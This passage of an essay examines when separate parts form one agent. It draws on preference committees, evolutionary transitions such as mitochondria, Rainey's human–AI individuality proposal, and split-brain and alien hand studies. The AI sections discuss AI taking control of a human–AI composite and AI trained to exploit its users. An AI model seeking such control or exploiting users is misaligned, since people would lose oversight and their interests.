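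These preferences are not obviously irrational. Nobody can charge the committee for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, because every member would have to approve every trade. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options. He suggests that people may be like this too, with inner parts that negotiate over what to do.

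The committee satisfies the Pareto condition even if its members have different beliefs, since it accepts every change they all want. Mongin's theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no complete ranking. Nakamura's theorem, which allows incomplete rankings only when the results of a plan are uncertain, doesn't apply either. The disadvantage is that the committee's final choice depends on its starting point. The savings pair would never leave a starting rate between 30 and 100, so whoever chose that rate may have more influence than either component.

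In 2023 Wentworth co-wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, a reply to his own argument, after another researcher convinced him that such a committee wastes opportunities. In the reply's example, John and David share a pizza. Occasionally someone offers them a different one at random, and either of them can veto the swap.

| Utility for | Cheese | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
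| John | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. Suppose that without the contract, they would get mushroom 30 percent of the time, anchovy 30 percent and pepperoni 40 percent. If the contract turns 10 points of mushroom into anchovy and 10 points of anchovy into pepperoni, the chances become 20, 30 and 50 percent, and each gains 0.1 utility on average.

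The two changes may not balance. If there are many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than mushroom for anchovy, David would lose by giving up his veto entirely. The contract can correct this by using a lottery to decide whether each of them gives up his veto, with the odds set so that they eat as much anchovy as before. As long as the committee has preferences like those of the savings pair at 10, 20 and 95, its members can gain from another such contract. These gains run out only when a single utility function can represent the committee's preferences.

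The argument shows that the members have an incentive to merge their values, but not that they will. They may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, and the contract has to be binding, since David would want his veto back as soon as they have an anchovy pizza. By the reply's own account, its set-up is also inconsistent, because the members think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they vote. That may be realistic if someone else, such as a designer, sets the committee's rules in advance.

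The argument also assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about which pizzas people will offer them. If they disagree, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, though according to the reply, bets or insurance might take its place. By Critch and Russell's theorem, the best contracts would then shift weight toward the preferences of whoever predicted the offers better. John and David would both have reason to sign such a contract, but it would not give the committee a single fixed utility function.

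## When separate organisms become a single agent

Some organisms have joined so completely that they can no longer live apart, even though they have no courts to enforce a contract like John and David's. Nearly every human cell contains mitochondria, which supply most of its energy and descend from free-living bacteria. The cells themselves descend from organisms that lived alone.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped such events together in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. In these transitions, units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a whole. Genes joined to form chromosomes, two kinds of microbe formed the complex cells found in plants and animals, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which only a few members breed. The book also covered new ways of passing on information, such as language.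 As *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains, a leading approach now excludes these and covers only transitions in individuality, which produce a new unit for natural selection to act on.

Biologists often treat an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, roughly the number of offspring it leaves. Bacteria and bees don't plan to have descendants, but treating them this way predicts much of what they do. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, extend this version of the intentional stance to groups. They argue that we can treat a group as a single agent only when conflict within it has negligible effects. A biologist can then think about an animal as one agent instead of as trillions of cells.

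### Selection within groups and between them

Natural selection can favour one kind of cell within every group and the other kind overall. Suppose cells called cooperators release a substance that helps every cell in their group, while cells called cheats benefit without releasing any. If a fraction x of the group cooperates, each cheat leaves 1 + 5x cells in the next generation. Each cooperator leaves 5x, because making the substance reduces its number of descendants by one.

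| | Cooperators and cheats at first | One generation later | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 and 20 | 320 and 100 | falls from 80% to 76% |
| Group B | 20 and 80 | 20 and 160 | falls from 20% to 11% |
| Both groups | 100 and 100 | 340 and 260 | rises from 50% to 57% |

Cheats do better than cooperators in both groups, but group A grows so much faster than group B that cooperators gain overall. If the groups never mix or break up, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 64 percent after three generations, then falls as cheats take over group A as well.

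The result is different if every new group starts from a single cell. A group of cooperators then grows fivefold in each generation, while a group of cheats only replaces itself. The two types don't compete within a group until a mutation produces a cheat. West and colleagues report that cells have come to depend on life in a body only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after dividing, such as animals, fungi and green plants. The lack of competition within groups may explain this. Slime moulds, which form bodies by gathering cells that were living separately, have only ever been multicellular for part of their lives. Even in a human body, which grows from one fertilised egg, a mutant cell that ignores the signals to stop dividing can start a cancer.

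Insect colonies reduce conflict in a similar way. A worker that helps its mother raise B extra offspring, at the cost of C offspring of its own, passes on more of its genes if

r<sub>h</sub>B > r<sub>o</sub>C,

where r<sub>h</sub> is its relatedness to the offspring it helps and r<sub>o</sub> its relatedness to its own. In ordinary sexual species, both are 1/2 if the parents mate for life, so the worker does best by doing whatever produces the most offspring. If the mother changes mates, the worker is helping half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4, and B must be more than twice C. When B is between C and 2C, the colony would produce more offspring if the worker helped, but selection favours workers that don't.

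### Rival criteria for a new individual

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two kinds of multilevel selection, building on work by John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler. In the first, a group's fitness is the average number of offspring its members leave, which is 4.2 for group A and 1.8 for group B. In the second, it is the number of new groups the group produces. Groups A and B have grown but produced no new groups, so they have no fitness of the second kind. Okasha suggests that a transition begins with the first kind of selection and ends with the second.

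The first kind is weak evidence of a new agent, because we can work out every number in the table from what each cell does and which cells are its neighbours. *The Evolution of Altruism* (2022) similarly criticises a model by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, arguing that its mathematics doesn't require a separate force of group selection.

Richard Michod thinks the important change is that fitness moves from the parts to the whole. In some volvocine algae, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat. The small cells leave no descendants, and the large ones would sink without them. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes the parts as having exported their fitness to the whole. But in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues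 (2022) argue that this metaphor has limits. If the number of colonies doubles and their average size stays the same, the number of cells doubles too, so over the same period the cells have done exactly as well as the colonies, even though they can no longer do well apart.

Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, look at the result of selection instead. They define an organism as a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. Each part must also have evolved to benefit the others, which excludes victims of deception, such as a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick because the cuckoo exploits instincts that evolved for raising the bird's own young. West and colleagues also require negligible conflict, but add that the parts must be unable to reproduce without one another. Human societies meet neither of these two conditions, and some insect societies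 meet only one. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees do need one another to reproduce, but between 5 and 14 percent of them compete wastefully to become queens.

A composite can also be unified in some matters and divided in others. West and colleagues would treat a colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* as one agent when it forages or clears away rubbish, but the queen and workers clearly conflict over how many male and female offspring to raise. *Contextual organismality* adds that whether a composite is unified can depend on its circumstances. Some single-celled microbes that normally compete will cooperate closely when starving, and form a structure from which a few disperse.

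### How a group starts to reproduce

Selection can favour groups that leave more offspring groups only once groups can reproduce, so it can't explain how they began to reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that the environment can make groups reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. In his example, bacteria in a pond need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface. Single cells settle on reeds there and grow into mats. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its founder came from, so mats have offspring even though no cell has evolved an ability to form groups. Over time, selection favours cells that disperse well and make longer-lived mats, and the mats may come to reproduce without relying on the spacing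 of the reeds.

Rainey also reports an experiment in which people provided the scaffold. His colleagues put equal numbers of red and green bacteria into 60 small wells, so that each well looked yellow. The two types differed only in their fluorescent protein, but the green cells grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture and used samples from each of the others to start two new ones. Yellow communities still existed after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the survivors at random, green cells took over completely.

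The yellow communities maintained a target that neither type of cell would have maintained alone, but the researchers chose that target. The researchers governed the communities from outside, by the test of who can reset the top-level goal, because they could have started selecting for red instead. Theoretical models suggest that, with enough time, red and green cells could evolve interactions that maintained the mixture even after selection stopped.

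### Partners that are not relatives

Queller calls transitions among relatives fraternal and transitions among unlike partners egalitarian. A skin cell or a worker bee can give up reproducing because its relatives pass on its genes. A bacterium and the insect it lives inside are unrelated and cannot pass on each other's genes, so each has to keep reproducing in some form, though they need not be equal in any other way.

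Joint reproduction is one way to align the interests of separate organisms. Aphids depend on *Buchnera* bacteria for certain amino acids, and mothers pass the bacteria on through their eggs. A *Buchnera* cell that harms its aphid therefore reduces its own chance of reaching the next generation. By contrast, a parasite that can easily move to another host may gain by taking as much as it can from its current one. West and colleagues note that bacterial lineages that evolved from parasites into helpful partners have tended to lose the ability to spread between unrelated hosts.

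A shared route into the next generation is not always enough to prevent conflict between partners. *Wolbachia* bacteria pass mainly through their hosts' eggs, and in some isopods, which are small crustaceans, they turn males into females because males can't transmit them. Queller and Strassmann conclude that partners also need ways of limiting conflict. Legumes send more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and some squid expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow. Such sanctions may keep partners cooperating without making them a single organism.

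Organisms that depend on each other have more to lose by separating. This dependence can arise by accident, because bacteria in small, isolated populations lose useful genes by chance and the host may evolve to take over the lost functions. Hosts can lose functions too, as in some worms that can no longer excrete their own waste and rely on bacteria to process it. But dependence does not remove every conflict. In *Melipona* bees, for example, more larvae develop into queens than the colony needs.

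### Whose goals survived in the mitochondrion

When separate organisms become one, the goals of one organism might govern the whole, the goals might merge, or the whole might acquire a new goal. The mitochondrion seems to be a clear case of the first outcome. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* infers that in the last common ancestor of all complex cells, about 1.8 billion years ago, mitochondrial DNA still coded for at least 69 proteins. In humans it codes for 13. According to *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*, nuclear genes code for the other thousand or so proteins that mitochondria use, which the cell makes outside the mitochondria and then imports. The nucleus also controls how mitochondria copy their DNA and make proteins from it.

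But many of the missing genes moved to the nucleus. *MitoCOGs* reports that most of the bacterial genes that cells retained had moved there early in the evolution of complex cells. If the nucleus governs the cell, some genes descended from the bacterium's help govern it. The move also changed what helps these genes spread. Mitochondria usually pass only from mothers to offspring, whereas nuclear genes pass through both parents. A gene that has moved to the nucleus therefore benefits from successful sperm or pollen as much as other nuclear genes do.

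Flowering plants show what happens when a mutation helps one of the two sets of genes and harms the other. *Selfish genetic elements* credits the botanist Dan Lewis with one of the earliest clear accounts of this conflict. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen. Suppose a plant produces 10 seeds and its pollen fertilises 10 seeds on other plants. A nuclear gene has an even chance of being in each of the 20 seeds, so it leaves 10 copies on average. A mitochondrial gene is in all 10 of the plant's own seeds and none of the others, so it also leaves 10. Then suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen and lets it produce 12 seeds instead. The mitochondrial gene leaves 12 copies, but the nuclear gene leaves only 6 on average.

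Many mitochondrial mutations of this sort exist, and Queller and Strassmann report that many nuclear genes have evolved to restore male fertility. They expect the host to win such conflicts more often, partly because useful mutations have more chances to arise in its larger genome. By the conflict test, then, the nucleus usually governs but loses some conflicts. It also has not eliminated competition among mitochondria. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* describes how a mutant that copies itself faster but produces less energy could spread and harm the cell. The most widely held theory is that inheritance of mitochondria from one parent evolved because it limits the spread of such mutants, though other explanations exist.

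The plant does not seem to have merged the two sets of goals either. Nothing in it adds up the nuclear loss of 4 copies and the mitochondrial gain of 2 to decide whether to make pollen. Whether it makes pollen depends on which mutations arise and which spread. Most other things that serve one set of goals, such as surviving a frost, also serve the other. They would serve any weighted sum of the two as well, so this overlap is no evidence of a merger.

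The third answer, a new goal, is partly right. Neither ancestor could have been adapted to reproduce a complex cell, since no such cell existed. But the genes from each ancestor still spread by leaving copies, and reproducing the whole cell has become almost their only way of doing so. Reproducing the cell is therefore a new goal for the whole but a subgoal for the parts, which serve it because of how they are passed on. The male-sterile plants show what can happen when the parts are passed on in different ways.

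### Rainey's proposal for humans and AI

Rainey thinks that people and AI systems could together become a new individual through an egalitarian transition, and calls this "imminently realizable". Phones already influence people's health, travel and choice of partner, all of which can affect how many children they have. Phones don't reproduce, but the law could require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Each pair of person and device would then produce pairs that resembled it. Rainey argues that selection would favour pairs that worked well together and would make people more dependent on their devices, until the law was no longer necessary.

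He considers the objection that the same argument would apply to hammers, which also affect fitness and change over time. He answers that a hammer can hardly respond to its user, whereas AI can learn from people and influence what they do next. He is more worried that a state or a religious group could, for its own ends, alter the algorithms that children inherit. The state or group would then shape the pair's goals without being a component of the pair.

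Rainey and Hochberg (2025) develop the idea in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, and Rainey (2026) distinguishes three routes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. In the first, large AI systems could persist without reproducing and have a lasting influence on which people have children. In the second, AI systems that reproduce could form partnerships with people. In the third, parents could hand AI down to their children, as in the 2023 proposal. Only the second and third routes would produce composites that reproduce.

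Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts a transition may not end up in charge. When complex cells evolved, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion. He argues that if selection acted on people and AI together, whichever part was better at coordinating the whole could take control, and people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they had built the AI. This is much less reassuring than Musk's view, in which the AI would be "you".

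The main objection is that AI systems do not reproduce jointly with their users. Rainey accepts this about present systems and counts today's language models among those that persist without descendants. The way AI systems spread also counts against his proposal. A company can send the same update to millions of unrelated people, so an AI's success depends on attracting customers, whether or not they have children. Suppose an assistant causes its users to have 10 percent fewer children but attracts twice as many new users as its rivals. It would spread in an open market, much as a parasite can when it moves easily between hosts, but would gradually die out if people could get an assistant only from their parents.

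A law requiring parents to copy their devices' contents would not be enough, because the next update could overwrite what the child had inherited. The law would also have to stop people from switching to something better. Even then, selection on the pairs would take human generations, while AI developers replace their models within months or a few years.

One could reply that joint reproduction is not essential. *Beyond society* (2009), an earlier paper by Queller and Strassmann, lists passing on genes together and belonging to the same species among the traits an organism can do without. A person and an AI could then be one organism if they cooperated closely enough and hardly ever conflicted. But joint reproduction is one of the main causes of such cooperation between unlike partners, so without it, something else would have to make them cooperate. Developers could try to achieve this by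 training the AI to benefit its user. If they trained it to benefit themselves at the user's expense, the user would be more like the bird feeding the cuckoo.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi 2026) responds to Rainey and Hochberg by separating evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. A person and an AI could think together without reproducing as a unit, and the reverse is also possible. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a single system of representations. At the highest level, the person and the AI would jointly maintain a record of events that each could revise. The record would guide memory, planning and action while remaining subject to the person's goals. Shi considers this level "not established". A navigation system, for example, is still an external support even for someone who can't find their way without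 it. The distinction matters here because a composite that reproduced as a unit would have a goal only in the sense that a plant does, and knowing that goal would not tell us whose plans the composite was carrying out.

Companies may be more likely than families to reproduce together with AI. Rainey suggests that a business could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit new people there. The new business would resemble the old one, and competition could favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably. Schönfeldt also looks to organisations in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, and finds it unclear how people and self-replicating AI would otherwise come under such selection. The employees' own children would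 play no part in this. Rainey expects such businesses to hire, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. The routines could then govern the business even if every employee disliked them. Employees could still resign, though, whereas a mitochondrion cannot live outside its cell.

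## Split brains and alien hands

Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that forms the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The cut can stop a seizure from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. If each hemisphere then has goals of its own, the patient is a composite agent, and we can ask which hemisphere governs.

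*Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter, 2018) reports that a neurologist thoroughly examined the first patients, operated on around 1940, and found little change, perhaps because the surgeon had not cut all the way through. In 1949 a neurophysiologist joked that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures.

In the 1950s, Roger Sperry and Ronald Myers found an effect of cutting the corpus callosum that earlier tests had missed. In animals, they cut both the corpus callosum and the point where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. They could then train an animal to choose O over X with one eye open and X over O with the other eye open, without the two lessons interfering.

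In 1962 Bill Jenkins had the operation, and Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga and the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen asked a psychologist to test him. Jenkins had to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. He scored zero using both hands together but succeeded with his left hand alone. The psychologist, who didn't know about the animal experiments, objected that people were supposed to use both hands for the test.

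### What the left hand can pick out

In most people, the left hemisphere produces speech. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and receives touch information from that hand and visual information from the opposite half of the visual field. Experimenters can therefore send a picture to one hemisphere by flashing it on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patient to turn and look at it.

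In one of Sperry's experiments, a patient looked at the middle of a screen while a dollar sign appeared on the left and a question mark on the right. He said he saw a question mark, and nothing on the left. Then, with his eyes closed, he used his left hand to draw what he had seen, and drew a dollar sign. When the experimenter asked what he had drawn, he said a question mark. Patients also failed to name objects shown on the left, but could pick them out from several others with the left hand.

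These experiments are good evidence that the operation divides information, but they don't show that it divides goals. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes more direct evidence from a patient, PS, who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When experimenters asked his right hemisphere in writing what job he wanted, he used his left hand to spell "race car driver" in Scrabble letters. When they asked him aloud, he said "draftsman". He also spelled his own name, Paul, so the hemispheres seemed to share an identity but have different ambitions. However, this is only one patient, and people with intact brains can also name different dream jobs within a few hours.

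### Reasons invented afterwards

When experimenters briefly showed PS's right hemisphere a written command to stand up, he stood. They asked him why, and he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." His left hemisphere produced this answer but had not received the command, so LeDoux and colleagues call it confabulation, a false explanation that the speaker believes. They connect it with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when events don't match their expectations and try to reduce the stress. PS found himself standing without having decided to, and giving a reason made this less strange.

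Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) report a more recent example in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. A patient called TJ could not arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then quickly made most of the patterns with her left hand, which would have been difficult if she could not see the blocks.

Flanagan argued that a person has a private way of knowing what they intend, whereas a group's spokesperson has to work out the group's intention. PS seems to have been in the spokesperson's position, since he observed his own actions and worked out a plausible reason for them. Most people's explanations of their actions may be much better than his. But a component that did not cause a composite agent's action can still give a fluent and sincere explanation of it, so we can't find out which component governs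 the agent just by asking it.

### One agent or two

Many researchers concluded that each hemisphere could be a separate conscious agent. Outside the laboratory, however, each patient seems like one person. Bogen remarked on patients' "social ordinariness", and they say they feel the same as before surgery. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, think a conscious right hemisphere would probably have made itself known, though they add that nobody has systematically observed patients in daily life. Their review matters because its twelve authors include people on both sides of the dispute.

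Patients can also report, with either hand or in words, whether something appeared in any part of the visual field and where it was. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when earlier patients said they saw nothing on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested the two-agent view in two patients with complete cuts. If each hemisphere were an agent that controlled only its own hand, patients should respond well to pictures on the left with the left hand, but badly with the right hand or in speech. The type of response made no difference, even when the patients were highly confident in their answers. However, they still could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017), a summary from Oxford University Press, describes one agent that sees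 the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but receives two streams of information that it cannot combine.

One of these patients, DDC, later took part in Pinto, Villa and colleagues' *Visual integration across fixation* (2023). When two shapes appeared on opposite sides, he did no better than chance at judging whether they matched, yet he was highly confident on 52 percent of trials. When both appeared on the same side, he did better than chance but was highly confident on only 21 percent. In a second experiment, he saw a shape and then a symbol indicating whether to report it, and he could combine the two even when they appeared on opposite sides. The researchers suggest that the operation destroys a fast, automatic way of combining information but leaves a slow, deliberate one.

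Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, explain the 2017 results without assuming a single agent. Either hemisphere may be able to point with either hand, and pathways deep in the brain may carry rough information about where things are. The hemispheres may also exchange signals through the body, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face, which researchers call cross-cueing. A patient called LB could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

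Pinto and colleagues reply that such a cue probably carries no more than one bit, which is too little for most of their tasks. But LB could tell eight numbers apart, which takes three bits, so cross-cueing may carry more if the patient has enough time. Reaction times could help settle this, but Volz and colleagues complain that the 2017 study did not report them for its spoken answers. The two sides also disagree about what that study found. Its abstract reports that patients recognised what they saw well above chance throughout the visual field, but Volz and colleagues maintain that only information about location crossed over, not identity.

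Volz and colleagues also point to evidence of separate processing. When a patient called JW saw the word "hot" on one side of his visual field and "dog" on the other, he used his left hand to draw a fire and then a dog on top of it, but he never drew the food. In another experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides of the visual field, but dividing the display did not help people with intact brains.

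Separate processing is weaker evidence for two agents than separate decisions would be, because an intact brain also does many things in parallel. De Haan and colleagues conclude that split-brain surgery largely splits perception, but that control of action remains unified under certain conditions. They also conclude that nobody yet knows whether a patient contains one conscious subject or two, and they mention answers in between, such as two subjects that share some experiences, or one and a half subjects.

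In one proposed experiment, a split-brain patient freely chooses one of four options and signals the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree about five times in 20. If the hemispheres agreed much more often, this might be because they make one decision, or because they have developed similar habits over a lifetime together. Frequent disagreement would be easier to interpret and would bear more directly on which component governs, since two components can have different goals whether or not both are conscious.

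### A centimetre of fibres

Two recent studies examine how much of the corpus callosum the hemispheres need to work together. At 22, a patient called BT had surgery to cut his corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that the surgeon had to stop early because an artery was becoming congested, which left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Bekir and colleagues compared BT with three patients who had a completely cut corpus callosum. In one test, they touched a patient's finger and asked the patient to identify the matching place on the same or the other hand. In another, blindfolded patients named objects by touch.

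| Correct answers | BT (partial cut) | NR (complete) | TJ (complete) | LJ (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating touch on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming objects in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming objects in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

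The researchers expected BT to combine visual information and little else, but he showed no disconnection on any test. In patients with complete cuts, they found no sign of the unified control of action that Pinto and colleagues had reported in such patients. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found in brain scans that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but not in those with complete cuts. BT took part in both studies, so the second is not independent support for the first.

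The behavioural comparison rests on four patients, only one with a partial cut. Some patients had very few trials, partly because the researchers stopped when a patient became frustrated. NR got three of five objects right, which the researchers counted as no better than chance, but with so few trials he would have needed four to pass. NR also did the block patterns equally well with either hand.

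The timing of the tests also complicates the comparison. The researchers first tested BT almost six years after his operation, but tested the others after 6 to 34 months. Other patients with only the back of the corpus callosum left had shown some disconnection when tested within six months of surgery. BT's brain may therefore have reorganised itself around the remaining fibres, and the complete-cut patients may have had less time to learn cross-cueing than those in the 2017 study. But if BT's result is repeated in other patients, unity does not increase steadily with the size of the connection, and a small connection in the right place may be enough to preserve it.

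Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, suggests this link may also be all a unified consciousness needs. The tests can't establish that, because they measured whether information crossed between the two sides, not what it was like to be BT.

### When the hands disagree

After the operation, some patients have lasting trouble with the left hand. Schechter mentions patients whose left hand pushes away a paper they are trying to read, or takes things they don't want from a supermarket shelf. This is a form of alien hand syndrome, in which a hand makes complex movements that the person does not intend. Strokes, tumours and degenerative diseases can also cause it. In 1908 the neurologist Kurt Goldstein described a woman whose left hand once seized her throat.

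Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome*, review cases published since 2010 and distinguish three types:

- In the **frontal** type, the hand gropes for objects and grips them. A man of 21 could not let go of things without help from his other hand.
- In the **callosal** type, the hands work against each other. A woman of 58 opened cupboards with her right hand and closed them with her left.
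- In the **posterior** type, the arm often rises or moves about by itself. A man of 80 asked for his to be tied to the bed.

The review counts 72 cases, but lists at least three patients twice and classifies one of them as posterior the first time and frontal the second. The types are probably less distinct than the list suggests.

The callosal type is the clearest example of conflict inside one person. *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* (Lunardelli, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) describes DA, a right-handed, 47-year-old town employee whose multiple sclerosis had damaged her corpus callosum. Her hands usually cooperated well, but when she opened a drawer with her right hand, she would push it shut with her left. If she opened her pocket, her left hand closed it immediately. Sometimes she reached for the pullover she wanted and found her left hand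 taking another, even from a different shelf.

The researchers gave DA tasks designed to provoke the conflict, but it never appeared, so the evidence for it is her own account. They did find a related problem when she wrote words from dictation with her left hand. She wrote some wrong letters, noticed the mistakes as she made them, and could not stop. She copied words without mistakes, so poor control of the hand does not explain the errors. Damage to the corpus callosum may have prevented information about the words from reaching the areas that control the left hand.

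### A goal or a movement pattern

If the goal of closing a pocket guided DA's left hand, that goal belonged to some system in her brain, probably in the right hemisphere, and not to the hand itself. Fetching a pullover from another shelf looks purposeful, but Lunardelli and colleagues suggest that things around her may have triggered the movements without any goal, much as some people straighten a crooked picture without thinking. They note that such movements become more common when patients are tired, anxious or not paying attention.

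Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, which suggests how to tell whether the system moving DA's left hand has a goal. If DA started to close an open pocket with her right hand, a system with the goal of closing the pocket would have no reason to interfere, but one that merely reversed whatever the right hand did would pull it open. If a button prevented the left hand from closing the pocket in the usual way, a system with a goal might try another way, while a fixed movement pattern would repeat itself. Nobody could do these experiments with DA, because the conflict never appeared during testing.

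PS is better evidence that a right hemisphere can have goals, since he spelled out an ambition with his left hand. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) also describes each hemisphere after the operation as a source of its own intentions. But even if DA's right hemisphere had intentions too, her left hand's odd movements may not have come from them. The frontal type of alien hand is weaker evidence still, because being unable to let go of a cup hardly suggests a goal.

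### Four answers about a pocket

Suppose for the sake of argument that some system in DA's brain did want her pocket closed. When she opens the pocket and her left hand closes it, the four tests give different answers about who governs.

DA governs by the first test because she sets the goals. She decided to open the pocket, and she can decide to look in her handbag instead. The system behind the left hand governs by the second test because it can block what she is doing, and at that moment she can't block it.

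By the third test, the left hand's system also seems to govern, since the pocket ends up closed. But this depends on our assumption that the system has a goal. If it only reverses what the right hand does, it would also reopen a pocket that DA had closed. The pocket would then always return to its starting state, and neither DA's goals nor any other component's would prevail.

The fourth test depends on how much of DA's behaviour we want to explain. A preference for a closed pocket explains this one episode. But if her left hand interferes with one action in 20, her own preferences predict the other 19, including getting dressed and going to work, so by this test she governs the composite overall.

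If no goal guides the left hand, DA is not a composite agent in this respect, because a component must have goals of its own. Her hand would be unreliable in the same way a car can be.

### Components that never shared a brain

The patients' ordinary social behaviour doesn't show that separate agents will cooperate once they are joined, because the hemispheres started with advantages that a person and an AI system would not have. The hemispheres had spent years in one brain before the operation and had learned the same language and habits. Afterwards they still shared a body, and each could see much of what the other was doing.

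The operation also leaves many connections intact. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses a patient in whom some brain networks still spanned both hemispheres four decades after surgery, and attributes this to pathways below the cortex. So even if DDC can combine information from both sides of his visual field, two systems with no such pathways might not be able to.

For similar reasons, BT's centimetre of fibres gives little support to Musk's hope that a fast enough link would make an AI part of its user. Those fibres joined areas that had developed together, and BT's brain had years to reorganise around them. The tests also don't measure agreement about goals. BT could name an object in his left hand because information reached his left hemisphere, but a planner with a different target savings rate could receive information just as well.

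The cases of conflict don't transfer easily to other composite agents either. DA's lesions affected much more than her corpus callosum, and most split-brain patients had severe epilepsy before surgery, so their symptoms may not come from the separation alone. Even when a patient's hands act against each other, both hemispheres depend on the same heart and are affected by whatever the patient does, whereas a savings planner can serve thousands of other people and keep running after its user has died.

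## Whether users of brain implants feel like the authors of their actions

The split-brain patient who stood up on a written command sincerely gave a reason for standing that had nothing to do with the command. People can also be wrong about whether they caused a movement at all. Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an action the sense of agency, and they find it hard to study because it is so constant in everyday life. A brain-computer interface makes it easier to study because an experimenter can change what happens between a person's intention and the movement that follows.

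### Predictions, results and clocks

According to the comparison theory, when the brain sends a command to move, it predicts how the movement will look and feel. If the result matches the prediction, the person feels that they made the movement. If the hand moves late or the wrong way, the feeling weakens. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) also describes cue integration theory, on which the brain infers who acted from several sources, such as touch and sight. On a third view, people judge this mostly after the event, by whether they intended what happened.

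These theories can make different predictions when a machine does what a person wants for reasons unrelated to the person's command. If people judge by the outcome, the machine's action will feel like their own.

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people whether they caused a movement. Another method uses perceived timing. A participant watches a fast clock, presses a key that sounds a tone, and says where the clock's hand was at each event. People perceive the press and the tone as closer together when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger. Many researchers treat this compression as a sign of agency that doesn't depend on what people say about themselves.

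When people perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter than it was, this compression may be a sign of something other than a sense of agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, compared people who triggered tones with a key and people who only listened to them. They found the usual compression, but the people who showed more of it did not report more agency. The compression also did not correlate with a second indirect measure, how much weaker a sound seems to the person who makes it. Direct reports are therefore better evidence of what people feel, though people can misreport their feelings.

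### A cursor moved by imagination

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor by imagining clasping their left or right hand. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the brain activity, and software decoded it as left or right. In each trial, an arrow showed the participant which way to move the cursor. Afterwards, the participant reported, yes or no, whether they had felt in control of it.

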